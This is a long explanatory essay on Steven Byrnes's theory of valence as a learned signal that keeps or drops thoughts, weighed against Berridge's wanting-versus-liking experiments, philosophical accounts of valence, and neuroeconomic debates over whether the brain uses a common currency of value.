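# How the brain learns good and bad feelings about concepts and uses them to judge plans

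## How reward, prediction and quick judgments fit together

People have good and bad feelings about ideas as well as about the things in front of them. Someone can like "the gym" or dislike "religion" in general, and those feelings make some plans attractive and others not. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and writes about the brain's algorithms, calls these feelings "learned normative heuristics" in *Valence & Normativity* (2023). They are rules of thumb, learned within one lifetime, for judging what to do and what to bring about.

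Someone sitting in a stuffy room might think, "I could open the window." They then either get up and open it or let the thought fade and carry on with what they were doing, usually without listing pros and cons. Byrnes (2023), in the *Introduction* to his Valence series, claims that a single signal in the brain determines which happens. If the signal is positive, the thought stays and may lead to movement, but if it is negative, the brain drops the thought and searches, partly at random, for another. He calls this signal valence, which means roughly how much a thought attracts or repels the person thinking it.

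Something this faint can still be a feeling, though the word may sound too strong. David Hume wrote in the eighteenth century that some desires are so calm that people know them mainly by their effects, and so mistake them for reasoning (*Of the influencing motives of the will*, in his *Treatise of Human Nature*).

The person can also reason about the choice. If they remember that the street is noisy at this hour, the window looks less inviting. On Byrnes's account, further thoughts keep coming up in this reasoning, each with its own immediate feeling, until one of them leads to action. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) distinguish more sharply between fast, instinctive reactions to danger and an analytic way of handling risk that relies on logic and deliberation. The two views are partly compatible. Careful analysis may well be a different way of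 working out consequences, but the person doing it would still need some feeling about those consequences in order to choose.

In *Feeling and Thinking* (1980), the psychologist Robert Zajonc extended the point to cars, jobs and houses. He argued that "I decided in favor of X" quite often means no more than "I liked X", and that people come up with reasons afterwards, largely to explain the choice to others. His best evidence came from experiments in which people reliably rated how much they liked things they could not recognise as old or new. These experiments show that people can like something without recognising it, but not that liking determines which house they choose. Zajonc admitted that he had little evidence on timing. He cited a 1909 experiment in which people judged their preferences no faster than they judged pitch or hue, but he thought it inconclusive because the experimenter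 had not matched the two kinds of comparison for difficulty. In a later chapter, he called the 1980 paper "rather speculative" and held that feeling and thinking ordinarily work together. A feeling can come first, and in some cases it very plausibly does, but that doesn't mean it always does.

### Judgments of fact and judgments of what to do

A heuristic is a fast procedure for getting an approximate answer. With the representativeness heuristic, for example, people judge how likely something is to belong to a group by how closely it resembles a typical member. They think a quiet man with neat handwriting is probably a librarian, even where salesmen far outnumber librarians. Whether he is a librarian is a question of fact, but Byrnes is interested in heuristics for judging whether an action is worth doing or a state of the world is worth bringing about. He calls these normative heuristics.

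A judgment of fact concerns how things are or will be, such as that the room is stuffy or that opening the window will let in noise. A normative assessment is a judgment that someone should do something, or that some state of affairs should come about. Philosophers following Hume call this the distinction between "is" and "ought", and economists distinguish "positive" from "normative" claims. Most practical disagreements involve both kinds of judgment. Scott Alexander points out in *Ethnic Tension And Meaningless Arguments* (2014) that people who argue over the minimum wage may disagree about whether raising it would reduce employment, and also about what companies owe their workers. Evidence on employment could settle the first disagreement without settling the second. In Byrnes's example, two friends can't agree on whether to go to a bar, partly because they disagree about whether it will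 be crowded and partly because they disagree about whether it would be rude to skip choir practice.

A person can immediately judge a possibility as likely or unlikely, and as good or bad, and can revise either judgment after further thought. "Normative assessment" therefore includes the slight, brief feeling of "no" at the thought of standing up, even if the person doesn't endorse that feeling or can't defend it.

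Even if the brain can predict what will happen, it needs a separate evaluation to choose what to do. Hume argued that reasoning can discover what causes what, but that the discovery doesn't move someone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. For example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt or go to market, and the arithmetic alone wouldn't lead him to do either. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." Byrnes makes a parallel argument about getting out of bed. A person can picture themselves standing up in the next minute and can equally well picture themselves still under the blanket, so being able to picture both can't explain which one they choose.

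Byrnes directs this argument against active inference, a theory in neuroscience that treats wanting something as a special kind of expecting it. Its supporters would dispute his starting point. Even if the argument is correct, it shows only that prediction without any preference does not determine the choice. Only evidence about brains can settle whether the preference comes from one signal or from twenty.

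### Reward, prediction error and the critic

Byrnes bases his account on reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal or computer program improves by acting and finding out how well things go. Reward is the signal that marks what is happening as good or bad. Unlike a reward in the everyday sense, it can be negative, as with a burnt hand. Byrnes holds that in animals, reward comes from innate drives, which are genetically specified circuits that mark pain as bad, eating when hungry as good, and so on.

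Reward alone arrives too late to guide much. Someone walking to a shop for sweets gets none on the way, so they would never set off if only present reward counted. They go because they have learned to estimate how much reward will follow from a situation, an action or a thought. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this estimate a value function. Hume described something similar when he wrote that desire and aversion spread from an object to whatever reason and experience reveal as its causes and effects.

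The learner also benefits from a world-model, which is the brain's learned model of how things are and what follows from what. Byrnes illustrates it with a ball. A person expects a toy shop to sell balls and expects a ball to bounce. If a particular ball hits the ground and stays there, they won't expect it to bounce next time, and they will buy a different one if they want a bouncy ball. If they then drop the ball on their own foot to see what will happen, and it really hurts, they learn a different kind of lesson, that dropping balls on one's foot is a bad idea.

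Both lessons depend on prediction error, the difference between what a learner expected and what happened, which the learner uses to correct the expectation. The dead bounce is an error about the world and corrects the world-model, while the sore foot is also an error about reward and corrects the value function. A single event can correct both. Suppose someone opens the bedroom window on the first night in a new flat, hoping for cool air, and hears lorries. Their world-model now includes the noise, and their estimate of how good it is to open that window has dropped. The next evening, the idea may seem slightly unattractive before they recall why.

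The two corrections use different information, which matters because if reward trained beliefs directly, pleasant beliefs would tend to survive whatever people saw. Byrnes's *Valence & Beliefs* (2023) illustrates this with an imagined person who keeps opening their wallet expecting to find it full of cash. People don't behave this way. They would like a full wallet, but they look inside, see that it is nearly empty and believe what they see. The separation is good enough to keep most people right about what is in their wallets, but it is imperfect, because what people want affects where they look and what they read, and therefore the evidence their world-model learns from.

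Model-based reinforcement learning combines a world-model with learning from reward. Byrnes says that the human brain works this way, which he concedes is somewhat controversial, though he thinks it shouldn't be. He means only that people have expectations, correct them when surprised, use them to make decisions, and learn from what hurts. He denies that the brain runs the algorithm of any particular machine-learning paper. His claim about the brain is so loose that it is hard to reject and rules out very little.

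Many reinforcement-learning systems have an actor, which selects what to do, and a critic, which learns from past rewards to estimate whether something is a good idea. Byrnes thinks the brain has this design too, except that its actor proposes whole thoughts. A thought might be a plan to open the window, a memory of last night's lorries, or a way of looking at the problem ("it's only noise"). The critic estimates how good the current thought is, and the brain keeps or drops the thought based on that estimate.

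Byrnes compares this arrangement to a bacterium that keeps swimming in its current direction while a control signal is positive and tumbles to a random new heading when the signal turns negative. He guesses that the human signal descends without a break from something similar in wormlike ancestors 600 million years ago. The ancestry is speculation, but the comparison illustrates an advantage of the design. The critic only has to give poor plans low estimates, not invent better ones, because the proposing part will then come up with something else.

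In the window example, the proposing part uses the world-model to produce the thought of opening the window, along with some expectation of what will follow. The critic attaches an estimate based on earlier experiences with windows and breezes. If the estimate is positive and nothing outweighs it, the person gets up. Then air or noise comes in, and any surprise corrects the expectation, the estimate, or both. Innate drives can also set the valence of a thought directly, as when pain strikes, so Byrnes describes valence as a mixture of reward and value function rather than as the critic's estimate alone.

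### Where the idea comes from

The ideas that Byrnes combined in 2023 all had earlier sources. Hume had argued that feeling lies behind every choice. Psychologists who studied thinking later lost interest in the subject, and Zajonc complained in 1980 that a six-volume handbook on learning and cognition had only one index entry for affect, the technical word for feeling. The neurologist Antonio Damasio then studied patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex who made disastrous personal decisions although their other abilities had survived, and he proposed that bodily feelings normally help people choose. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defined affect more narrowly, as a felt "goodness" or "badness" that comes quickly and automatically, for example in response to the word "treasure", and described how people rely on it in judgments and decisions. Alexander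 applied the idea to politics in a 2014 essay. He argued that being "for" or "against" something as vague as Israel or religion isn't a definite position on fact, morality or policy. In his account, people attach good or bad "karma" to the concept, and it spreads to any proposal that carries the concept's name. Byrnes connected these ideas to reinforcement learning in the Valence series, five posts that he published on the forum LessWrong in December 2023. In June 2026 he rewrote a passage of the second post about cases in which the feelings attached to the parts of a thought don't seem to add up.

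In that second post, Byrnes uses the phrase "learned normative heuristic" to explain what purpose liking a broad concept serves if it isn't a judgment about any particular act, which Alexander's essay leaves open. Byrnes argues that the liking helps produce such judgments, because a plan appeals to a person more the more it involves a concept they like. He finds arguments over whether to be pro- or anti-capitalism annoying and largely meaningless, but he doesn't want people to give up such feelings altogether, because a brain needs rules of thumb from earlier cases to assess plans and futures it has never met before.

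The Valence series is a theoretical proposal posted on a forum. It reports no experiments, and Byrnes says that he is simplifying and doesn't understand all the details. Other people ran most of the relevant experiments, usually for other purposes, such as finding out how animals learn about food or how people come to like a brand. Their results can agree with the proposal without testing it against a rival theory. No experiment could test one part of the proposal, the claim that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence." Byrnes writes that this should feel almost like a tautology, and it very nearly is one as he uses the word "valence", because if a person opened the window, the thought of opening it had positive valence. The window example therefore explains what the theory means but doesn't support it.

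The claims that could turn out to be false concern the details. Does the brain have one signal of this sort, or several that compete? What does the signal attach to, and what is a person doing when they like or dislike a whole concept? How does a concept acquire its good or bad feeling, and can every such feeling be traced back to innate drives? Since a plan usually involves many concepts, how do the feelings about them combine, and how much do they distort what the person believes? When should a person trust a feeling learned from familiar cases in an unfamiliar one, and how can they check or change it?

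## What valence is and what it attaches to

"Valence" has dozens of meanings in the scientific literature. Byrnes uses it for a signal that keeps a thought or throws it out. According to his *Introduction*, a thought that is kept gets stronger, and if it includes a plan to move right now, the movement will probably happen. If the thought is part of a sequence, such as one line of a song that someone is singing, the next part will tend to follow.

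This definition leaves open how valence feels and how the brain calculates it. Neuroscientists call the motor neurons in the spinal cord a "final common pathway" because the many parts of the brain that influence movement can do so only through them. Byrnes thinks valence is a final common pathway for decisions. Systems all over the brain contribute to it, so the calculation may be complicated even if it produces a single signal.

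Byrnes's comparison with a swimming bacterium captures most of this. A person's "heading" includes their plans as well as their current actions, so someone happily packing for a trip may stop when it occurs to them that the trip will be dreary. The comparison fails in one respect, because a tumbling bacterium loses its old heading, whereas Byrnes thinks the brain tries to keep the attractive parts of a thought and replace the rest. Someone who wants fresh air away from the lorries may go from "open the window" to "open the one at the back". The brain can do this only to a limited extent, because the parts of a thought constrain each other, and the flat may have no window at the back.

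### Thoughts rather than things

Byrnes takes mixed feelings about going to the gym to mean that a person can think about it in different ways, and that these thoughts differ in valence. The thought "I will go to the gym and keep my New Year's resolution" attracts them, while "I will go to the loud, cold, smelly gym" puts them off. On Byrnes's account, valence belongs to each thought rather than to the trip itself, which would otherwise have to be positive and negative at once. He describes valence as a function that takes a thought in a particular person's brain and returns a single number. The concept of the gym can push that number up or down, but it is rarely a whole thought by itself.

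So people can change their minds about the gym without learning anything new. Someone who already knew it was smelly may decide not to go just because they start thinking about the smell. A friend who says "think how good you'll feel afterwards" may not be telling them anything they didn't know either. Whether they go depends on how they're thinking about the gym when it's time to leave.

Valence attaches to thoughts, but it feels like a property of the things we are thinking about. In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes says that he likes the moon, and that its coolness seems to him to belong to the moon itself because he gets an impression of coolness whenever he sees or imagines it. But his brain assigns a valence to every thought he has about the moon, so he would get that impression whether or not the moon itself was cool. He compares this to the illusion that a refrigerator light is always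 on, which arises because the light is on whenever anyone opens the door to look.

Byrnes suspects that the illusion of coolness in the moon itself contributes to some philosophers' belief that goodness is an objective feature of the world. He rightly apologises for explaining this belief instead of arguing against it, because an impression people can't avoid may still be accurate. People can't help seeing a full moon as round, for example, and it is round. A better reason to locate the coolness in the thought is that it varies between people, and with how one person thinks about the moon, while the moon stays the same. This is a good reason to place valence in the head, but it doesn't settle whether anything is objectively good.

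### Wanting without liking

A thought can attract people without being pleasant or being about something pleasant. Byrnes gives the example of a person in a cold room who goes upstairs to fetch a sweater. They don't enjoy climbing the stairs, but they do it, so the thought that got them moving had positive valence, mainly because it included the expected result. On the stairs they are thinking "I'm getting a sweater", not just "I'm walking up the stairs". A thought can also have positive valence because something good is happening now, as during a back massage, and only then would people call the experience pleasurable. Byrnes thinks they usually mean that it is a fairly stable state that they want to stay in while it lasts and return to when it is over.

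The sweater example doesn't rule out the possibility that wanting is just expecting pleasure later, because the sweater is warm. Experiments on rats make a stronger case against this view. In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine, one of the brain's chemical messengers, produced pleasure. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, recalls that he believed it too, largely because of Roy Wise's evidence that dopamine-blocking drugs made animals gradually stop working for food, as though it no longer tasted good. But an animal might also stop because it no longer wants the food, even if it still tastes good. Berridge therefore measured enjoyment by facial expressions, which don't require the animal to work for anything. Babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and rats do much the same.

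*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum to an injected neurotoxin. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily and pursued no other reward, but they showed the normal signs of enjoyment when experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths. Dopamine-depleted rats also learned to gape at the sweet taste after being trained to dislike it, which suggests that their expressions weren't just a fixed reflex to sugar. When Berridge's group instead stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, rats became intensely eager to eat but showed no more enjoyment of the food than before.

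Berridge calls what dopamine supplies "incentive salience", or "wanting", with quotation marks because people need not be aware of it. Studies of people broadly agree with those of rats. Reducing dopamine lowers people's ratings of how much they want more of a food or drug, but not of how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes. Among patients who take medicines that directly stimulate dopamine receptors, 15% or more develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, apparently without getting extra pleasure from them. Robinson and Berridge also describe cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless and that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

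Rats can even come to want something painful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used light to stimulate neurons in the central amygdala when rats encountered a rod that gave them painful shocks. The rats kept going back and shocking themselves. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found that such rats would overcome a barrier to reach the rod, and that stimulating just the neurons with one type of dopamine receptor was enough to produce the attraction. When Warlow and colleagues paired the stimulation with innocuous stimuli, its effect was neutral, which is evidence against the explanation that the rats went back because the stimulation itself felt good.

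Byrnes treats incentive salience as almost the same thing as valence. If a piece of cheese has incentive salience, a thought that attends to the cheese has positive valence. The experiments show that attraction and pleasure can occur separately, as his definition requires. But they mostly concern rewards and the cues that predict them. Byrnes's valence is also supposed to determine whether someone files a tax return, and the experiments don't show that one signal controls both attraction to rewards and decisions of that kind.

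Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, questions the separation between wanting and liking, calling it "apparent". He argues that genes which make something a reward have to make the animal both work for it and feel something on getting it, so it is efficient for them to specify the goal once for both purposes. This is a good reason to expect wanting and liking to match most of the time, but they could still separate under drugs, brain damage or artificial stimulation, the source of much of Berridge's evidence. Berridge and Kringelbach also trace wanting to a large, widely distributed brain system and pleasure to a few small "hotspots".

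### Arousal and imagined feelings

Byrnes calls a thought "aversive" only if it combines negative valence with arousal. Arousal is the body's level of activation, which can show as a faster heartbeat. Someone working on an equation might think, "What if I subtract 3 from both sides? No, that won't work." They drop the idea, so it had negative valence, but their heart doesn't race and people wouldn't normally call the thought aversive.

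Berridge describes an experiment that separates valence from arousal more directly. Thirsty people saw pictures of faces too briefly to notice them, and then had a drink. Happy faces made them want the drink more. After angry faces, they poured less, drank less and were willing to pay less than after neutral ones. If the faces had only aroused people, angry faces should have made them want the drink more too. People reported no change in mood after either kind of face.

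Valence is also easy to confuse with the thought of a feeling. People can picture a purple tree outside the window without believing they see one. Similarly, someone who says "I would be so incredibly angry!" may have a slightly raised heart rate, but they are imagining fury while feeling only mild anger. Byrnes thinks imagined valence works the same way. The brain's world-model receives a copy of the valence signal and learns to predict it, just as it learns to predict sights and sounds.

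Someone setting an alarm on Sunday evening for an early gym session may accurately imagine how much they will hate the idea of going when it rings. Although they are imagining reluctance, the real valence of the thought of setting the alarm is positive, or they wouldn't be setting it. But the imagined reluctance is part of that thought, so it can lower the thought's real valence. If they picture the cold morning vividly enough, they may not set the alarm.

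### Command or representation of value?

Philosophers usually use "valence" differently, to mean how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels, and they disagree about what this consists in. Barlassina's *Valence* defends a view he developed with Max Khan Hayward, that an unpleasant experience is unpleasant because it contains a command about itself, "Less of me!", and a pleasant one contains the command "More of me!" Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, argues that valence represents how good or bad something is for the organism in evolutionary terms. On his view, this representation is nonverbal, more like the impression people can get, without counting, that one crowd is larger than another.

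In Barlassina's example, a person with a twisted ankle wants the ankle to heal, but also wants the pain to stop, even if stopping it would do nothing for the ankle. If the unpleasantness only represented the ankle as being in a bad state, it would motivate the person to treat the ankle but not to stop the pain. Similarly, someone who has eaten a hot pepper runs to the fridge for milk even though they know their mouth is undamaged.

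Carruthers could answer both cases. He distinguishes feeling that something is bad from judging that it is. A trainee doctor and an expert may both judge an injury to be bad, but only the trainee, who isn't yet used to blood, feels it as bad. Similarly, a burning mouth could feel bad to someone who knows it is fine, much as a visual illusion persists after people know the truth. He also allows that people evaluate their own mental states. In his account of depression, someone looks at a blue sky that would normally please them, feels nothing, and finds that lack of joy bad. Pain could seem bad in the same way, which would explain why people want it to stop. This explanation works, but it needs one evaluation of the ankle and another of the pain, while Barlassina's account needs only a command.

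Carruthers mainly argues that the command is unnecessary because learning and choice can be fully explained without it. If an apple turns out better than someone expected, their brain raises the value it has stored for eating apples and uses that value in later choices. Barlassina replies, in effect, that this explanation leaves out why people want to be rid of the pain itself. But he accepts that hunger can make people eat even when it feels neither good nor bad, and he admits he doesn't know why evolution would have added commands about experiences to motives that already work without them.

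Carruthers's other evidence is weaker. He expects a command to involve brain areas that plan actions, and says that valence signals appear mainly elsewhere, such as in the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes. This argument depends on his guess about where a command would be found in the brain. He also points out that people stare at gruesome accidents, though they should look away if the bad feeling is a command that says "Less of me!" Barlassina could reply that something other than valence holds their attention. On balance, Carruthers explains learning better, but Barlassina has a simpler explanation of why people take painkillers.

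All three authors use the word "valence", but the dispute is not about Byrnes's signal. If the walk upstairs is slightly unpleasant, the philosophers would say that experience has negative valence, while Byrnes would say the thought of fetching the sweater has positive valence. In the models of choice that Carruthers relies on, the brain combines valence with the likelihood of success and the effort required before it decides, whereas Byrnes's valence is the final judgment. Carruthers treats the rats' wanting without liking as an urge to act that is separate from valence, but for Byrnes that wanting is very close to being valence.

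The difference affects whether people count as selfish. Carruthers warns that if valence drives every decision and is a command about one's own experience, people only ever act to get experiences for themselves. Byrnes's definition doesn't imply this, because the thought the brain keeps can be about anything, including a sweater for somebody else.

### What would count against the definition

Byrnes's claim that people do what has positive valence is nearly a tautology, so no anecdote could refute it. If someone remembers doing something that seemed purely repellent, he says they must have had some motive, even if only morbid curiosity or the wish to get it over with. The cocaine users don't refute the claim either, because he could say that the thought of pressing the cocaine button had positive valence, whatever they reported.

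The proposal could still fail if nothing in the brain did the job he describes. If neuroscientists found that several systems could each start a voluntary action and that their outputs never met in a common signal, there would be no valence in his sense. They might instead find a promising signal that they could measure without looking at what the animal did next. If that signal were valence, raising it artificially should make the animal carry on with whatever it was doing, and lowering it should make the animal break off. The shock-rod experiments come fairly close to testing this. In a fear-learning task, however, the same stimulation made the rats more defensive, so those neurons may contribute to valence but can't simply be the signal itself.

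The claim covers only voluntary actions, since a muscle spasm doesn't require an attractive thought. But in *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes defines voluntary actions as those that the brain's main reinforcement-learning system controls using valence. Anyone could then dismiss even a good candidate counterexample by calling the action involuntary, so it matters whether there is independent evidence that it is involuntary.

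If the brain discards unpleasant thoughts, planning for a disaster should be difficult. Byrnes says that people often fail to do it, but that they can sometimes reframe the thought as a pleasant one. For example, someone who can't bear to think about their side losing a war may happily think about the enemy losing it, and plan for that.

Anxious rumination is harder to explain. Byrnes imagines a parent whose child hasn't come home by curfew and who wonders whether the child is injured, under arrest or dead. These thoughts repel the parent, but they keep coming. Byrnes also holds that people usually work out how something might happen because they want it to happen, which would mean that the parent secretly wants the child to be in danger. He finds that implausible in most cases and accepts rumination as a counterexample to his rule.

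He attributes this to involuntary attention, as with a very itchy arm. He thinks the itch signal travels to the brainstem and from there acts directly on the pathways that control attention, without involving motivation. The person can then hardly think about anything else. Negative valence still discards each thought about the itch, but only another thought about the itch can replace it, sometimes the same one. He suggests that the bodily feeling of anxiety restricts the parent's thoughts in the same way.

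This explanation isn't entirely ad hoc, since itches hold people's attention whether or not Byrnes is right about valence. It also fits the way the parent moves from one disaster to the next, as one would expect if the brain kept rejecting each thought and had only similar ones to replace it with. But he offers no evidence that anxiety holds attention through a route like the one he proposes for itches.

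Carruthers's explanation of why people stare at accidents suggests a different account of the parent. He thinks that bad things attract attention because they are important to know about, and that negative valence helps draw attention to them. On this account, the parent keeps worrying because the thoughts feel bad. Calming the parent's body could help compare the two explanations. If the worrying stopped while the danger still felt just as bad, that would favour Byrnes. This would be hard to arrange, because whatever calmed the parent would probably also make the danger feel less bad.

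## Whether the brain has one signal for value

Suppose someone has to choose between the gym and choir practice. On Byrnes's account, the thought of each gets a valence, a single number, even though exercise and singing have little in common. Many neuroscientists similarly assume that the brain converts the worth of food, money, rest and company into a common currency, a single scale for comparing different kinds of options. Others think that it seldom does this, and some of their objections also apply to Byrnes's account.

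### The case for a common currency

Choosing between one piece of chocolate and two is easy. *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making* contrasts this with choosing between chocolate and a salad, which requires weighing taste against health. Levy and Glimcher, who defended the idea of a common currency in *The root of all value* (2012), wrote that "just counting will not help" when options differ in kind.

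Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, calls this the "How else?" argument. Without a common scale, a brain would have to learn separately how much chocolate is worth how much rest, how much rest is worth how much money, and so on. Ten kinds of goods make 45 pairs. If chocolate began to make someone ill, the brain would have to correct nine of them, but with a common scale it would only have to lower the value of chocolate. A common scale would therefore be useful, but the brain may have found a way to choose that takes less computation.

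Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks activity across the brain using blood oxygen, provides more direct evidence. Sripada points to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, and the ventral striatum, deeper inside. Activity in both regions rises with the expected value of what people are offered, whether that is food, money, a consumer product or the sight of an attractive face. This activity also helps predict what people will choose.

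Sripada relies partly on a 2013 meta-analysis of fMRI studies by Bartra, McGuire and Kable. According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024), they found that different networks respond differently, and that some seem to track how important an option is. Importance is a poor guide to choice, because a terrible option can be as important as an excellent one. *The role of reinforcement learning and value-based decision-making frameworks* describes a meta-analysis in which several regions responded to the value of rewards overall, but only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded to the value of each type of reward taken separately.

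In an experiment by Chib and colleagues, one part of this cortex tracked how much people were willing to pay for goods as different as snacks and trinkets. Walasek and Brown (2023) doubt that there is a universal scale, but in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* they report that part of the same region tracks the rate at which people trade money for a look at attractive faces. In *Common Sense in Choice*, Shuster and Levy (2018) had people choose between a safe option and a lottery that they either read about or heard about. A program that had learned to estimate value from brain activity in the visual trials could also do so in the auditory ones. This suggests that the signal doesn't depend on whether people read or hear the offer. It is weaker evidence that unlike goods share a signal, because both kinds of trial offered lotteries.

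If the ventromedial prefrontal cortex contained the brain's only common scale for value, people with damage there should struggle to compare different kinds of things. The patients whom Vaidya and Fellows (2020) discuss in *Under construction* don't fit this prediction very well, because they could still rate complicated things reliably. However, they used different information to do so. When choosing between politicians, for instance, they gave competence less weight than other people did, but gave attractiveness about the usual weight. Several studies have found that such patients contradict themselves more often, preferring A to B and B to C but then C to A, though another found that people can form consistent preferences without the region. The region seems to help with some evaluations, but it doesn't seem to be the single place where the brain brings them all together.

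In *Inverted activity patterns in ventromedial prefrontal cortex during value-guided decision-making*, Papageorgiou, Sallet and colleagues (2017) found that activity in macaques' ventromedial prefrontal cortex also reflected the value of their choices, but in the opposite direction from the human signal. The region may well carry information about value in both species, but researchers can't assume that more activity always means more value.

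### Why a correlation may not be enough

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but deny that it normally chooses this way. They define value as a number that an option has by itself, so an orange should have the same value next to an apple as next to a car. The scale must also be cardinal, meaning it gives the size of the difference between two options as well as their order. A list of finishing positions in a race isn't cardinal because it doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour.

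Sensible choices don't prove that someone has such a scale. Hayden and Niv borrow the economist Milton Friedman's example of a good billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, though he may know none. Economists can similarly describe people as if they were maximising a number. But a person can consistently prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of numbers will reproduce those choices.

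To find a signal for value in the brain, neuroscientists usually estimate how much a person or animal values something from its choices, then look for activity that correlates with the estimate. But anything else that influences choice will also correlate with it. A better offer attracts more attention, causes more arousal and makes an animal move more vigorously, and activity related to any of these could look like a value signal.

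Recordings from individual neurons raise a further problem. Tremblay and Schultz (1999) found neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that responded more strongly to the better of two options. These neurons' response to the same option was weak when the alternative was better and strong when it was worse. Hayden and Niv take this to mean that the neurons reflect a preference the brain has already formed, rather than a value it uses to form one. The neurons might instead be adjusting to the range of options on offer, because their firing rate is limited. Some later studies also found responses that varied less from one pair of options to another.

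Rich and Wallis (2016) showed monkeys pictures that stood for four amounts of juice, from 0.05 to 0.30 ml, and could tell from activity in the orbitofrontal cortex which amount was on offer. But the neurons may only have been distinguishing four outcomes, as they might distinguish four colours. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons encode value, their response to two offers of 0.05 ml together should resemble their response to one offer of 0.10 ml, even if the monkey has never seen the combination. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this. A positive result would be impressive, but a negative one would be less decisive because a second sip may be worth less than the first.

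They also describe what they call "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". Even if some neurons matched an animal's preferences perfectly, researchers couldn't show that the neurons encoded value rather than preference unless the two sometimes differed, and they have no independent measure of value. The best they can do is change an animal's preference for something without changing what it is worth, for example by making it more familiar. When researchers have done this, activity in the orbitofrontal cortex has changed too.

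This counts against economic value but not against valence as Byrnes defines it, because valence should change whenever the preference does, whether for good reasons or bad ones. His definition also allows an orange's valence to depend on what it is compared with, because "an orange instead of a car" is a different thought from "an orange instead of an apple".

### Choosing without a common scale

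Hayden and Niv's positive proposal is a bigger threat to Byrnes's view. They argue that people often choose well enough without calculating any overall value. Someone who is very thirsty can choose an orange over a car, and someone who needs to get across town can choose the car, without working out what either is worth. When options are similar, people can use a shortcut such as the "priority heuristic". Someone looking for a flat might compare the rents first and take the cheaper flat if the difference is large enough. Otherwise, they compare the next most important feature, such as the area. Laboratory studies suggest that people tend to look up one feature across all the options, rather than finding out everything about one option before moving on to the next.

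The brain may also learn what to do without learning what each action is worth. Researchers in reinforcement learning use the word "policy" for a set of tendencies to act. Suppose four actions bring an animal 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The animal may end up always choosing the third, with tendencies of 0, 0, 1 and 0. This is an excellent policy, but the tendencies no longer show that the second action was better than the first, or that the fourth was as good as the third.

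The example comes from the actor-critic design, which Byrnes also uses. In the version that Hayden and Niv describe, the critic estimates how well things are going overall, and prediction errors then strengthen or weaken the actor's tendencies. The actor can choose an action without using the critic. On Byrnes's account, the brain also relies on the critic when choosing an action. Someone could therefore accept that the brain has an actor and a critic but reject his account of decisions.

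An experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) supports the idea that people learn tendencies of this kind. Participants learned which of two options brought rewards more often, and which of two others brought punishments less often. They then chose between the worse of the rewarding options and the better of the punishing ones. They tended to choose the punishing option, even though an option that sometimes brings rewards is plainly better than one that sometimes brings punishments. They had learned to choose it over the other punishing option, and seem to have carried the habit into a comparison where it made no sense.

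### Learning with a currency and deciding with one

Sripada replies that a policy learner does have a common currency, but uses it while learning rather than when choosing. During learning, rewards of every kind, from food to safety, have to go into a single total, because the total determines how much each tendency strengthens or weakens. Once the animal has learned, it can act quickly without comparing values. Sripada therefore distinguishes a currency for deciding, which the brain uses to compare options, from a currency for learning, which it uses only to train the tendencies that later produce the choice.

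This point is correct but limited, and making it means accepting much of Hayden and Niv's case. They had already said that reinforcement-learning models assume a common currency of reward, because these models add rewards together. Their argument was about what happens at the moment of choice.

Sripada also concedes that someone who uses the priority heuristic doesn't calculate the overall value of each flat. But they first had to choose that shortcut over a slower, more careful method, and he thinks people make this choice by weighing each method's likely benefits against the time and effort it takes. Kool, Gershman and Cushman found that people relied more on careful planning when accuracy earned larger rewards, but only where planning made them more accurate. A simple rule of trying harder when the stakes are high would not predict that exception. Sripada adds that the evidence on how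 people choose methods isn't decisive, and even if people compare methods on a single scale, they needn't use that scale to compare flats.

His distinction fits well with the context effects in the Palminteri experiment, where people's preferences changed with the setting. Rewards and punishments could have been on one scale while participants were learning, even though the resulting tendencies reflected only which option in each pair had done better. These effects are harder to reconcile with a currency for deciding. Its defenders could say that the brain stores values relative to what a setting usually brings, so that a small loss counts as good where people expect large ones. That would explain the choices, but values from the two settings would then no longer be comparable, and the purpose of a currency is to compare unlike things.

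Walasek and Brown's general objection is that a common currency requires fixed rates of exchange between the features of an option, but people's rates shift. Sripada considers two job candidates, Ann, who has a good personality and a poor work ethic, and Ben, who is the reverse. Half of the employers prefer each. Then Sue, who is very similar to Ann, applies. Typically, about half of the employers still choose Ben, while about half of those who preferred Ann now choose Sue. Employers were as likely to choose Ann as Ben before Sue applied, but are only half as likely to afterward.

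Here Sripada distinguishes utility in economics from value in neuroscience. Utility summarizes consistent preferences, and this pattern breaks the rules of consistency. Value is supposed to be part of the mechanism that produces preferences, and a mechanism can produce inconsistent ones. He illustrates this with multi-attribute decision field theory, a model in which an employer's attention moves at random between features and each candidate accumulates points for doing better on the feature in focus. Only Ben gains when the employer attends to work ethic, but Ann and Sue both gain when the employer attends to personality, so they split those wins.

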